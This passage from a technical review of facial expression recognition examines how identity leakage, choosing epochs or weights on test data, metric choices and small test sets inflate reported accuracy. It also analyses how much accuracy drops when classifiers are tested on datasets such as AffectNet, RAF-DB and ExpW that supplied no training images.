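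Kim and colleagues do not make clear how they divided the data. They mention using 80% for training and 20% for validation, but also four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the data serves once as the test set. When a journal reviewer asked how the data was split into training, validation and test sets, they repeated the 80% and 20% figures in their published reply and mentioned no separate test set. They never say whether sequences from the same person could appear in both the training data and the data used for evaluation.

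The choice of weights is also a problem. Accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 99.69% depending on the weights, and was highest with 25% for the network and 75% for the SVM. The paper states that the weights were computed on validation data, but the highest accuracy in that search is also the headline result, so the same sequences were probably used both to choose the weights and to calculate the final score.

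*A Hybrid Model for Driver Emotion Detection Using Feature Fusion Approach* (Sukhavasi, Sukhavasi and colleagues, 2022) reports 98.5% accuracy on KDEF (98.57% in the abstract) for a driver-monitoring system. The system feeds Gabor and LBP features into a small convolutional network and passes the output to an SVM. Sukhavasi and colleagues split every dataset 80:20 into training and test images. They mention no validation data and do not say whether the same people appear in both the training and test images. They also report 98.6% on KMU-FED, which contains 55 infrared sequences of only 12 drivers.

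### Identity leakage

Identity leakage occurs when pictures of the same person are in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by matching a test face to a training picture of that person, which it could not do with a stranger.

If everyone in a dataset poses every expression, a classifier gets far more help from a training photograph of the same person making the same expression than from recognising the person alone. KDEF has 4,900 photographs, covering 70 people, seven expressions and five camera angles, with two photographs for each combination. Every test photograph therefore has nine others that show the same person with the same expression, one of them from the same angle. If a random split puts 80% of the images in the training set, the match from the same angle will be there four times out of five. The chance that all nine are missing is $0.2^9$, or about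 one in two million.

JAFFE has about three photographs of each woman for each expression, so the same thing happens on a smaller scale. In CK+ the companions are even closer, because they are neighbouring frames of one recording. Suppose researchers take $m$ frames from each sequence and assign each frame to the training set with probability 0.8. The chance that a test frame has at least one training frame from its own sequence is

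$$1-0.2^{\,m-1}$$

If images are split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, frames from the same video sequence can end up in both sets. When each sequence contributes three frames, as in the versions of CK+ with about 980 images, a test image has a 96% chance of having at least one other frame from its sequence in the training set. With five frames per sequence, the chance is 99.8%. These frames all have the same label, so a classifier that finds the nearest training image will nearly always be right, regardless of what it has learned about expressions.

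How much leakage adds to the score depends on how hard the dataset is. Turan and Lam reached 95.3% on CK+ with LBP while keeping each person's images on one side of the train-test split, so leakage can add at most about five points to a result like theirs. The scores of competing recent CK+ papers all fall within that five-point range. On KDEF, the best hybrid from Cha and Kwon scored only about four points lower on new people, but with frontal photographs alone, each picture has only one other of the same person making the same expression, instead of nine.

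### Ten patients, tested both ways

The difference was much larger in a hospital study. For *Cross-Patient Evaluation of CNN-Based Facial Expression Recognition for Intubated ICU Patients*, Fathonah, Setyaningsih and colleagues (2026) filmed 33 videos, each 30 to 60 seconds long, of ten conscious patients who could not speak because of a breathing tube. Medical staff checked the labels, which the researchers then merged into three classes. "DiscomfortFace" covers pain, nausea and airway suctioning, "NormalFace" neutral and sleeping faces, and "NaturalBody" requests, agreement and refusal.

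In one study, researchers took three frames per second, cropped the faces, and added copies that were rotated, blurred or darkened, some with tubes and masks added. They split the images into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing only after adding these copies. DenseNet121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, labelled all 271 test images correctly, and ResNet50 missed one.

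In the second test, DenseNet121 was trained on nine patients and tested on the tenth, with each patient left out in turn. Accuracy averaged 45.1% and ranged from 15.8% to 64.3% across patients. Labeling every image DiscomfortFace would give 44.6% accuracy, because 796 of the 1,785 images have that label.

The comparison between 45.1% and 44.6% is rough, because the first figure weights every patient equally and the second weights every image equally. The network may have learned a little, since its mean AUC was 0.62 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random face from a class above a random face from outside it. But accuracy varied across the ten patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about 34% to 56%.

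Three things made the first test easy. The 1,785 images average 54 per video, so a test frame typically had about 38 training images from the same recording. The images were altered before the split, so a test image could also be a darkened or rotated copy of a training image. And in this dataset, unlike in KDEF, knowing the patient helps predict the label. Only three of the ten patients have any NaturalBody videos, two have no DiscomfortFace videos, and one, patient P004, has only NormalFace videos. A network that recognises P004 can therefore classify those images correctly without using the expression. When P004 was the patient left out, accuracy fell to 15.8%, the lowest of the ten.

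Splitting the data by video, with the same patients in both the training and test sets, would have helped to separate the effect of near-identical frames from the effect of recognising the patient. Fathonah and colleagues did not do this, and it would have been difficult with so few videos per patient.

The leaky test was also too easy to show which training settings would work on new patients. Of the six settings they compared, four scored 100%, including one without altered copies or any other protection against overfitting. They still conclude that retraining the last half of the network is the best option for small clinical datasets. But even with the pretrained network frozen and only a new last layer trained, accuracy on this test was 86.7%, almost twice what the retrained network achieved on new patients.

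EfficientNetB0 probably scored 38.01% because its training failed, which is a simpler explanation than the subtle expressions and medical devices covering the face that the study cites. NormalFace makes up 103 of the 271 test images, or 38.01%, and the reported precision of 0.1445 is the square of that share. A network that labels every image NormalFace would produce both figures.

Earlier research in intensive care reached higher accuracies on new patients. Fathonah and colleagues cite a study of 63 patients that reached about 56% for several levels of pain, and they attribute the difference mainly to their own stricter test. But the earlier study also kept training and test patients separate, so its larger number of patients and different labels are more likely reasons.

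### Choosing the model on the test data

Testing a model on people who were not in its training data does not prevent inflated accuracy if researchers use the test results to choose the model. Research on micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements lasting half a second or less, had this problem from at least 2019. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to NMER, an entry in a 2019 contest that required entrants to publish their code.

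The contest data contained 442 clips of 68 people, and entrants tested on each person in turn. A network's accuracy on a small test set goes up and down from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next. NMER's code scored the network on the test person after every epoch and kept the best score. Nobody could do this in real use, because the correct labels would be unknown.

The effect is large because each person supplied only six or seven clips. Suppose a classifier that is right half the time is tested on six clips after each of ten epochs. If the ten results were independent, the best would average 4.8 correct out of six, or 80%. Results from successive epochs of one network are similar, so the real gain from picking the best one is smaller.

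Varanka and colleagues ran NMER and two other entries both ways. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

| Method | Same number of epochs for everyone | Best epoch on each test person |
|---|---|---|
| NMER | 49.6 | 77.2 |
| STSTNet | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| Off-ApexNet | 70.3 | 83.8 |

Only NMER originally chose the epoch on test data, so as submitted it was six or seven points ahead of the other two. On equal terms, it was more than 20 points behind. Choosing the epoch properly, on a fifth of the training data, also gave 49.6%. The researchers found eight articles with public code that probably contain this kind of leak, including NMER, and 22 that compare their results with NMER's. They suspect the habit came from general image recognition, where test sets are so large that choosing the best epoch on them makes little difference.

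Information from the test set can also reach the model before training begins. This happens when researchers scale features by an average over all images, select features using the whole dataset, or design a network by trial and error on the clips used to test it. It also happens when they add synthetic faces from a generator trained on the test faces.

The weights in the CK+ hybrid from Kim and colleagues raise the same concern to a lesser degree. Choosing one number on 327 sequences leaves much less room to fit chance variation than choosing a separate epoch for each person. The hybrid reduced the SVM's 17 errors to one, but some of that gain would probably disappear if the weights were chosen on other people.

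### Fewer classes, kinder averages and borrowed baselines

Leaving out an expression usually makes the task easier, particularly if people confuse it with others. Georgescu and colleagues' local SVMs scored 3.7 points higher on AffectNet when contempt was left out, which is more than the difference between most competing methods. Both results are legitimate, but an accuracy labeled only "AffectNet" doesn't show whether contempt was included.

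"F1" can also refer to several different scores. The example classifier that nearly always answered "happy" had a macro-F1 of 0.43. Weighting each expression's F1 by its number of faces gives 0.87. Micro-F1, which pools the errors of all classes before computing a single score, equals accuracy when each face has exactly one label, and is 0.91 here. Varanka and colleagues found that the weighted and pooled versions also gave higher scores than macro-F1 on micro-expressions, while computing macro-F1 for each test person and then averaging gave much lower scores. A person who never shows fear can add a zero for fear to that average, even if the classifier made no mistakes. Combining the predictions for all test people before computing F1 avoids this problem.

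Overall accuracy is less informative on FER2013 than on KDEF, where the classes are equal in size. Sukhavasi and colleagues report 84.4% on FER2013 and compare it with the 75.4% from Georgescu and colleagues, a figure they copied from the original paper. The two sets of test images cannot be the same, because Sukhavasi and colleagues tested on a fifth of FER2013, about 7,177 images, and the official test set has 3,589. Their network has three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 32 filters, far fewer than the networks it appears to beat by nine points. Given how many FER2013 labels are wrong, the result needs to be repeated on the official test set before the gain can be attributed to the network's design.

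Baselines copied from earlier papers can also make comparisons on CK+ unreliable. Kim and colleagues claim an improvement of 0.59 points, or about two of 327 sequences, over a combination of a convolutional network and SIFT features that had reached 99.10%. But they list a "small number of classes" as that method's weakness in a table of earlier work, so by their own account the two results are for different tasks. Varanka and colleagues ran every method in their comparison themselves, with five random starts each, which takes longer but removes doubt about whether the results are comparable.

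### How far chance alone can move a score

Even a clean test gives an estimate, and a small test set gives a loose one. Suppose a classifier is right on 174 of the 183 JAFFE photographs that remain without the neutral faces. The accuracy is $\hat p = 0.951$. The usual margin of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works badly so close to 100%, where it can run past the maximum. The Wilson interval avoids that:

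$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n=183$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the centre is 0.942 and the margin is 0.032, so the interval runs from 90.9% to 97.4%. Another method that scores 93% or 97% on the same number of photographs may be no better or worse. For 326 correct out of 327, the interval runs from 98.3% to 99.9%, which includes the SIFT-based method's accuracy of 99.10%.

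The formula treats the 183 photographs as independent, but they come from ten women, with about 18 photographs each. If the nine errors are spread out, roughly one per woman, this hardly matters. If all nine fall on one woman, the classifier is always right for the other nine women and right half the time for her. The standard deviation between women is then about 16 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 5 points, and with only ten people the 95% margin of error is about 11 points. The accuracy is still 95%, but the classifier may fail badly on one person in five, ten or fifty, and testing it on more photographs of the same ten women would not determine which.

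Which people are used for training and which for testing matters even in larger datasets. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, measured this for the detection of action units in BP4D+, a widely used video dataset. They divided the people into three groups at random, trained on two groups and tested on the third, and repeated this with four different divisions. No person was in both the training and test data in any split, and the network and its settings stayed the same.

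For action unit 24 (pressing the lips together), F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.32 depending on who was in the test group. This movement is rare, and its share of the frames varied from 2.6% to 5.5% in one set of three groups. The 95% margin for F1 was only 0.02 for action unit 6 (raising the cheeks, as in a smile) and averaged 0.065 over the twelve action units. AUC varied about half as much for most action units, because it doesn't depend on a fixed threshold for counting an action unit as present.

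Hinduja and colleagues compare the 0.065 with the spread among 17 published models, whose average F1 on BP4D+ ranges from 0.627 to 0.668, and conclude that the models' ranking is unreliable. This comparison overstates the uncertainty, because 0.065 is the typical margin for one action unit in one test group, while the published figures average over twelve action units and usually several groups, which cancels much of the variation. If the twelve action units varied independently, the standard deviations in the paper would imply a margin of about 0.023 for their average in a single group. An expressive test group affects several action units at once, so the true margin is probably between 0.023 and 0.065. The gap of 0.041 between the best and worst models may well be real. Gains of 0.01, which Hinduja and colleagues describe as typical of new papers, are well within the noise unless researchers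 compare both models on the same groups.

### A test that would support the claim

In a credible test, researchers divide the people into training, validation and test groups before extracting frames or creating altered copies, so that all images of a person stay in the same group. They use the validation group to choose the number of epochs, the fusion weights, the SVM's settings and which features to keep. They fit scaling, PCA and any face generator on the training group only, and use the test group once, at the end.

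Because the result depends on how people are divided into groups, the researchers should repeat the evaluation with several random divisions and run the baselines on the same divisions. Every method is then tested on the same easy and difficult people, which removes much of the noise from the difference between their scores. The researchers should report the classes, the number of people and images, and recall for each expression and macro-F1 from the pooled predictions. They should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole people instead of single images. These results measure performance on new people from the same dataset, so a claim about other cameras or other ways of labelling needs a test on another dataset.

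Small hybrids need only modest computing time. Dividing CK+ into five groups of people, repeating that ten times and trying ten settings each time takes 500 training runs. If Cha and Kwon's reported training times for CK+ are for a single run, the full procedure would take just under three hours with their LeNet-5 hybrid and four days with their ResNet-18 hybrid. Testing on each person in turn takes more computing time because KDEF needs 70 models instead of five for each division.

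Setting people aside for validation also lowers accuracy because it leaves fewer for training, which matters most in a dataset of only ten people. A properly validated result will usually be lower than those already published, and Varanka and colleagues warn that inflated results discourage work that can't match them. Reviewers who expect every new method to beat the best published number make this worse.

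For clinical data, recruiting people takes the most resources. Given the variation between patients that Fathonah and colleagues found, estimating average accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 35 patients. Each would have to consent and be filmed, and medical staff would have to label the recordings.

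## Accuracy when the test images come from another dataset

Even when a within-dataset test uses new people, its images come from the same studio or web searches as the training images, and the same annotators labelled both. Researchers remove these shared conditions by measuring cross-dataset accuracy, which is accuracy on a dataset that supplied no training images. Any difference between a classifier's training data and its later input is called domain shift.

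Accuracy can fall sharply on a new dataset. After training on RAF-DB, POSTER++ correctly labels 92% of the RAF-DB test faces, but only 49% of the faces in AffectNet and 52% of those in ExpW. Aleksandra Jamróz, Patrycja Wysocka and Piotr Garbat published these results in January 2026 in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*.

### Three networks on three web datasets

Jamróz and her co-authors compared POSTER++ with two older networks. DAN, from *Distract Your Attention* (2021), adds four attention modules to a ResNet-18. DMUE, from *Dive into Ambiguity* (She, Hu and colleagues, 2021), is designed for ambiguous labels. Jamróz's team trained each network separately on each of three datasets, then tested every version on all three with the same seven expressions. The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1, both in per cent.

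| Network | Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 67 / 67 | 75 / 63 | 54 / 39 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 49 / 47 | 92 / 87 | 52 / 39 |
| POSTER++ | ExpW | 42 / 36 | 77 / 59 | 73 / 50 |
| DAN | AffectNet | 62 / 62 | 65 / 53 | 46 / 34 |
| DAN | RAF-DB | 40 / 39 | 76 / 68 | 37 / 28 |
| DAN | ExpW | 44 / 43 | 65 / 52 | 60 / 44 |
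| DMUE | AffectNet | 62 / 62 | 62 / 53 | 39 / 31 |
| DMUE | RAF-DB | 45 / 44 | 80 / 73 | 47 / 35 |
| DMUE | ExpW | 48 / 46 | 75 / 60 | 65 / 49 |

The fall from 92% to 49% overstates how much accuracy POSTER++ loses by training on a different dataset, because AffectNet is also a harder test than RAF-DB. POSTER++ reaches only 67% on AffectNet even after training on it. A fair comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set. On AffectNet, POSTER++ scores 49% after training on RAF-DB and 42% after training on ExpW, 18 and 25 points below that 67%.

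Comparing a network's scores across test sets can also hide a loss in accuracy. POSTER++ trained on AffectNet scores higher on RAF-DB (75%) than on AffectNet (67%), but its RAF-DB score is 17 points below that of the version trained on RAF-DB. Networks trained on AffectNet or ExpW scored higher on RAF-DB than on their own dataset in five of six cases, and the same on both in the sixth. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) also found RAF-DB the easiest of its datasets and ExpW the hardest.

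On a given test set, POSTER++ loses 15 to 25 points of accuracy, 19 on average, when its training images come from another dataset instead of the same one. Performance on rare expressions can drop more than accuracy suggests. On the RAF-DB test set, training on AffectNet instead of RAF-DB lowers accuracy by 17 points and macro-F1, which weights all expressions equally, by 24. Training on ExpW lowers accuracy by 15 points and macro-F1 by 28.

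Some of the loss may come from having fewer training images. The seven-class AffectNet training set has 280,401 images according to *POSTER++* (2023), 23 times as many as RAF-DB, and Jamróz and her co-authors did not repeat the experiment with equal numbers. Other factors also matter, because POSTER++ scored lower on AffectNet when trained on ExpW than when trained on RAF-DB, even though ExpW is several times larger. DAN and DMUE scored higher when trained on ExpW.

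### Checking the reproduced scores

A badly trained network makes this comparison less reliable, so the within-dataset results need to match the published ones.

| Network | RAF-DB, published | RAF-DB, reproduced | AffectNet, published | AffectNet, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 92.2 | 92 | 67.5 | 67 |
| DAN | 89.7 | 76 | 65.7 | 62 |
| DMUE | 88.8 | 80 | 62.8 (eight classes) | 62 (seven classes) |

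The published DMUE figures come from a comparison in *Rethinking the Learning Paradigm for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022). POSTER++ matches its published accuracy on both datasets, but on RAF-DB, DAN falls 14 points short of its published accuracy and DMUE falls 9 points short. Jamróz and colleagues call the differences "overall negligible" for their purposes, but DAN's shortfall is larger than the 11 points it appears to lose on RAF-DB when trained on another dataset. Measured against the published 89.7%, that loss would be 25 points. A properly trained DAN might also transfer better, so the true loss is unknown.

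The cause of the shortfall is unclear. Jamróz and her co-authors adapted the original code to their hardware, most often by changing the batch size (the number of images the network processes before each update). The original DAN started from a network pretrained on a large face-recognition collection, and they do not say whether their version did.

The POSTER++ results deserve the most weight. The model's losses of 15 points or more on RAF-DB and AffectNet are far too large to be chance, since the standard error of a single accuracy on those datasets is below one point. The ExpW results are harder to check because ExpW has no official split and the paper does not describe its split.

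### Twelve datasets and three commercial products

In an earlier study, *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021, revised 2023), Suresh, Yeo and Ong tested many more combinations, using six lab and six in-the-wild datasets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on faces, on one dataset at a time and tested it on each of the other eleven, which gave 132 pairs of training and test sets. They then trained on eleven datasets together and tested on the twelfth. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

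| Test set | Setting | Trained on the same dataset | Best single other dataset | Trained on the eleven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | Lab | 90.9 | 51.8 (RAF-DB) | 51.8 |
| GEMEP | Lab | 83.1 | 36.2 (FER2013) | 34.6 |
| CK+ | Lab | 90.9 | 85.5 (Oulu-CASIA) | 88.6 |
| Oulu-CASIA | Lab | 65.4 | 60.0 (AffectNet) | 64.6 |
| KDEF, frontal | Lab | 89.8 | 77.8 (AffectNet) | 83.9 |
| IASLab | Lab | 91.2 | 80.4 (AffectNet) | 80.4 |
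| EmotioNet | Web | 89.1 | 82.1 (AffectNet) | 82.5 |
| SFEW | Films | 45.7 | 53.0 (AffectNet) | 54.7 |
| RAF-DB | Web | 85.3 | 79.8 (AffectNet) | 78.6 |
| Aff-Wild2 | YouTube | 58.5 | 58.8 (AffectNet) | 60.3 |
| FER2013 | Web | 70.5 | 57.7 (AffectNet) | 58.5 |
| AffectNet | Web | 55.8 | 45.3 (RAF-DB) | 48.6 |

Average accuracy was 76.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset, 42.0% after training on a single other dataset, and 65.6% after training on the eleven others. Two small lab datasets, JAFFE and GEMEP, account for most of the 10.8-point gap between the first and last averages. Without them, those averages are 74.2% and 70.1%, a gap of about 4 points.

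The within-dataset scores for those two datasets are doubtful. GEMEP consists of video clips of ten actors, from which Suresh and her co-authors took about two frames per second. They describe an 80/10/10 split of the frames but do not mention keeping frames from the same clip or person together, so identity leakage may have raised the score. The JAFFE test set had only 22 photographs. These problems may make the loss of accuracy look larger than it is, but accuracies of 52% and 35% on new datasets are still poor.

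Cross-dataset accuracy rose by about 10 points with each tenfold increase in the number of training images, and AffectNet, the largest dataset, was the best single training source for eight of the twelve test sets. On SFEW, which has only 743 training images, a network trained on AffectNet beat one trained on SFEW itself. But RAF-DB, with about a third as many training images as FER2013, was the better source for eight of the ten other datasets. Its sharper images and more careful labels are likely reasons.

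Models that were more accurate on the dataset they were trained on were not always more accurate on another. POSTER++ trained on AffectNet was 11 points more accurate than this ResNet-50 on AffectNet, but about 5 points less accurate on RAF-DB (75% against 79.8%). The two teams prepared AffectNet differently, and a network that tended to predict happy faces would have had an advantage on RAF-DB.

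Suresh and colleagues also ran three commercial products on the test images. On average, Amazon Rekognition scored 30 points below the network trained on each dataset, Face++ 25 points below and Microsoft Azure 17 points below. Microsoft withdrew its emotion service in June 2022, so Azure's figure covers only seven datasets. Part of the gap came from a missing label and undetected faces. Rekognition had no neutral label, and neutral faces made up 17% of the images in an average test set. Face++ failed to find a face in 68% of the FER2013 images. These results are several years old, and the companies have since changed or withdrawn the products.

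### Handcrafted and hybrid classifiers on new datasets

Researchers have known about the problem since handcrafted features were standard. In *Cross-database evaluation for facial expression recognition* (2014), Mayer, Eggers and Radig argued that testing classifiers across databases is a more reliable measure of how well they generalise than testing within one. Suresh and colleagues list the 2014 system's accuracy on CK+ as 66.2% after training on other data.

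Most early tests used CK+ and JAFFE. Yang, Vuksanovic and Ma trained an SVM on LBP features from 700 CK+ images and tested it on all 213 JAFFE photographs (*Effects of Region Features on the Accuracy of Cross-database Facial Expression Recognition*, 2020). The table compares their results with others for the same pair of datasets.

| Features and classifier | Accuracy on JAFFE after training on CK+ (%) | Figure from |
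|---|---|---|
| LBP of the picture with its background, SVM | 18.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| LBP of the cropped face, SVM | 33.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| LBP of the eyes, nose and mouth, SVM | 50.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Boosted LBP, SVM (2009) | 41.3 | Suresh and colleagues |
| HOG, SVM (2015) | 42.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| Network features and centralised binary patterns, SVM (2017) | 34.6 | Yang and colleagues |
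| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 24.5 | Suresh and colleagues |

Cropping out the background raised accuracy on JAFFE from 18.8% to 33.3%, while within-dataset accuracy on CK+ fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.4%. The within-dataset test therefore did not reveal that the background was a problem. It was also too easy, because Yang and colleagues took up to five frames from each CK+ sequence and do not mention keeping them together in cross-validation. The 50.2% is slightly optimistic because they tried several combinations of facial regions and reported the one that did best on the JAFFE test images.

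Liu and Chen's 2017 system is a true hybrid that combines learned features with a relative of LBP. It reached 97.6% when trained and tested on CK+ and 88.7% when trained and tested on JAFFE, but only 34.6% when trained on CK+ and tested on JAFFE. Accuracy on JAFFE was therefore 54 points lower when the system was trained on CK+ instead of JAFFE. All three handcrafted systems that used only the relevant parts of the face or a stronger description than plain LBP did better. This is weak evidence against hybrids, because the systems also differed in training and choice of images. The ResNet-50 result is even weaker evidence, because testing on 22 photographs gives it a standard error of about nine points.

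Li and Deng (2019), in *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias*, made a fairer comparison, using seven datasets and the same linear SVM for handcrafted features (HOG) and learned features (the output of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise people). In the within-dataset tests, no one appeared in both the training and test images. The averages below are percentages calculated from their results for seven expressions.

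| Datasets | HOG, same dataset | HOG, other datasets | Learned, same dataset | Learned, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 63.4 | 39.0 | 63.8 | 39.4 |
| Three lab datasets only | 77.5 | 60.9 | 66.6 | 50.8 |
| Three web datasets only | 52.2 | 35.0 | 63.0 | 43.1 |

Overall, both kinds of feature lost about 24 points. HOG was 10 points better when both datasets came from a laboratory, and learned features were 8 points better when both came from the web. Each kind of feature was also ahead by a similar margin in the within-dataset tests. Li and Deng conclude that learned features have a smaller percentage drop, but for the seven-expression task the average drop in their table is 36% for HOG and 38% for learned features.

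Li and Deng report 39.1% accuracy with HOG and 49.9% with learned features when training on RAF-DB and testing on FER2013. Their network had never been trained on expressions, and fine-tuning it would probably have put the learned features further ahead on web images. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 in the twelve-dataset study reached 54.6% with the same training and test datasets, although the two studies used different versions of RAF-DB.

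Handcrafted features seem to transfer about as well as fixed face-recognition features, and worse than fine-tuned networks on everyday photographs. Few studies have tested whether adding handcrafted features to a strong network helps on a new dataset. Cha and Kwon retrained their hybrid for every dataset, and Galkaduwa, who concludes that HOG generalises poorly to uncontrolled images, also trained a separate classifier on each dataset. A useful experiment would be to train a modern network with and without HOG or landmark angles on RAF-DB, then test both versions on AffectNet and ExpW.

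### Differences between the images

Testing on another dataset changes at least three things: how faces with a given expression look, how often each expression occurs, and how annotators apply the labels. If $x$ is an image and $y$ its label, these are changes in $p(x\mid y)$, in $p(y)$ and in the rule that assigns $y$ to $x$.

Li and Deng trained a linear SVM to identify which of seven datasets a face came from, using 500 images from each. They had aligned the eyes and mouths and cropped most of the background, and they tested the SVM on people who were not in the training images. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

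When the task was to identify which dataset an image came from, CK+ and Oulu-CASIA were the easiest to recognise, and AffectNet and RAF-DB were the most likely to be mixed up. HOG features worked better than learned ones for this task. Li and Deng attribute the result to differences in cameras, lighting, image processing and the people photographed. Different mixtures of expressions could also have helped identify the datasets, because a happy face is more likely to come from AffectNet than from a balanced lab dataset.

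An expression classifier could in principle learn to ignore these differences between datasets, but nothing in within-dataset training discourages it from relying on a detail that happens to accompany an expression in only one dataset.

Resolution is one difference between datasets. Faces in AffectNet average 425 by 425 pixels, while those in ExpW range from 23 to 180 pixels across. Enlarging a 23-pixel face to the 224 pixels that many networks take as input does not restore the wrinkles around the nose, so a network that learned to recognise disgust from those wrinkles will miss it in the smallest ExpW faces.

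Posed faces also differ from spontaneous ones. Suresh and colleagues trained on five lab datasets combined and reached 47% to 51% accuracy on RAF-DB, about 30 points below the network trained on AffectNet. Training on five in-the-wild datasets combined gave 78% to 91% on CK+, a lab dataset. The lab datasets are also far smaller, with at most a few thousand training images in total, so these results cannot separate the effect of posing from the effect of the amount of data.

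### Differences in class frequencies

As with the classifier that nearly always answered "happy", accuracy depends on the mixture of test faces. If $\pi_k$ is the share of test faces with expression $k$ and $r_k$ is the recall for that expression, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_k \pi_k\,r_k$$

Suppose recall is 95% for happy faces and 50% for fearful ones. With 70 happy faces and 30 fearful ones, accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. With 50 of each, it is 72.5%.

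*POSTER++* reports an accuracy of 92.2% on RAF-DB and an average recall across expressions of 86.0%. If the RAF-DB test set had equal numbers of each expression, the model's accuracy would therefore be about 6 points lower. AffectNet's validation set is balanced in this way, so class frequencies explain roughly 6 of the 25 points between the model's within-dataset scores on RAF-DB and AffectNet.

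The effect was larger for the classifiers that Mollahosseini and colleagues tested when they introduced AffectNet. They first used a test set with its natural mixture of expressions, then repeatedly drew balanced samples from the same images, labeled by the same annotators. Accuracy fell from 60% to 37% for HOG with an SVM and from 72% to 54% for AlexNet, an eight-layer network. For a version of AlexNet trained with heavier penalties for errors on rare expressions, accuracy only fell from 64% to 63%, because its recall was similar across expressions.

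Class frequencies in the training data also affect individual predictions. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(k\mid x)\propto p(x\mid k)\,\pi_k$$

A face may fit fear and surprise equally well and no other expression. In the training data that Suresh and colleagues used, fear made up 2.3% of RAF-DB and surprise 10.5%, so a well-calibrated classifier trained on RAF-DB would give such a face an 82% probability of surprise (10.5/12.8). In FER2013, fear is more common than surprise, at 14.3% against 11.0%, so a well-calibrated classifier trained on FER2013 would give the same face a 57% probability of fear.

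Jamróz and her co-authors found errors that fit this explanation. The version of POSTER++ trained on ExpW, which has many neutral faces, labelled too many AffectNet faces neutral. It did worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest expressions in ExpW.

### Differences in labelling

FER2013 and FER+ contain the same photographs with different labels, so cameras and lighting can hardly explain why Georgescu and colleagues' visual-words method was 14 points more accurate on FER+. Later papers also disagree about where the FER2013 labels came from. *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) attributes them to two people, and Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, attribute them to one. The original paper describes them as search keywords checked by human labellers.

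The label an image receives depends heavily on how many people annotate it. Barsoum and colleagues treated the majority choice of ten crowd workers as correct and checked how often smaller groups chose the same label. Three workers did so for 46% of the images, five for about 67% and seven for more than 80%. Some of that rise is automatic because the smaller groups were part of the ten, but a label from one or two people can still easily differ from the one a larger group would give.

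For AffectNet, two trained annotators independently labelled 36,000 images and agreed on 60.7% of them. They chose from eleven categories, including "none", "uncertain" and "no face", which FER tests normally leave out. When both annotators chose one of the seven usual expressions, their agreement averaged about 73%, with each expression weighted equally. Agreement was highest for happiness. When one annotator chose fear, the other chose surprise for 15% of the images.

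A classifier can exceed this 73% agreement between annotators, although POSTER++ scores 67%. Suppose 80% of annotators would call a face fearful and 20% would call it surprised. Two random annotators agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a classifier that always predicts fear matches a random annotator 80% of the time. Disagreement still limits accuracy, because no classifier can predict which annotator labeled an image.

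In the double-labelled set, Mollahosseini and colleagues settled some disagreements in favour of the original search term. They settled the rest, on about 28% of the images, at random.

Kim and Wallraven selected 800 AffectNet images that looked confusing, 100 for each of eight labels, and asked 13 people to label them again. Of the 10,400 votes, 83% differed from the original label, and many of these were for neutral or happy. Because of how the images were selected, 83% is not a reliable estimate of disagreement across AffectNet as a whole. The votes do show that the original and new annotators drew the line between a weak emotion and a neutral face in different places.

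Such habits cause errors only when the dataset changes. Suppose the annotators of one dataset label a faint smile neutral, and those of another label it happy. A network that learns the first rule perfectly will classify every faint smile correctly on the first dataset and incorrectly on the second, even if the photographs in both come from the same camera.

The gap is even wider when the labels aren't based on an annotator's impression. In *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026), psychologists at University College London ran the commercial program AFFDEX on 250 videos from five databases. Most of the people filmed were watching clips, and the labels appear to name the emotion that the clip or task was meant to evoke. AFFDEX matched 34.4% of the labels, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five emotions. It was right for 94% of the happy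 videos but only 16% of the fearful and 14% of the sad ones, and it labelled 132 of the 250 videos happy when only 50 had that label.

AFFDEX's developers had trained it on spontaneous reactions to videos, so a lack of spontaneous training data is not an obvious explanation. Some people probably smiled at a frightening clip or showed very little expression, and AFFDEX may have described their faces correctly and still been scored as wrong.

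Jamróz and her co-authors attribute much of the accuracy loss in their tests to the datasets having been labelled independently. When they trained POSTER++ on RAF-DB and tested it on AffectNet, it often confused surprise with fear, as AffectNet's own annotators did. But RAF-DB also has very few fearful faces, and its photographs differ from AffectNet's, so the errors alone don't show the cause. Having about 40 people relabel a sample of AffectNet's test faces, as was done for RAF-DB, would help separate these explanations. If POSTER++ agreed much better with the new labels, the improvement would be the part of its 18-point loss due to labelling, and the rest would have to come from the images, the class frequencies and the smaller training set.

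## Methods meant to make a classifier transfer

Relabelling part of AffectNet would measure one cause of the lost accuracy but would not recover any of it. To recover it, researchers have mostly changed how they train the network. Whether a product can use their methods depends on whether training requires images from the place where the classifier will be used.

### With or without images from the target

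Domain adaptation trains the classifier on images, usually unlabelled, from the target, which is the dataset or setting where it will be used. Domain generalisation uses no target images, so a single network has to work for every target.

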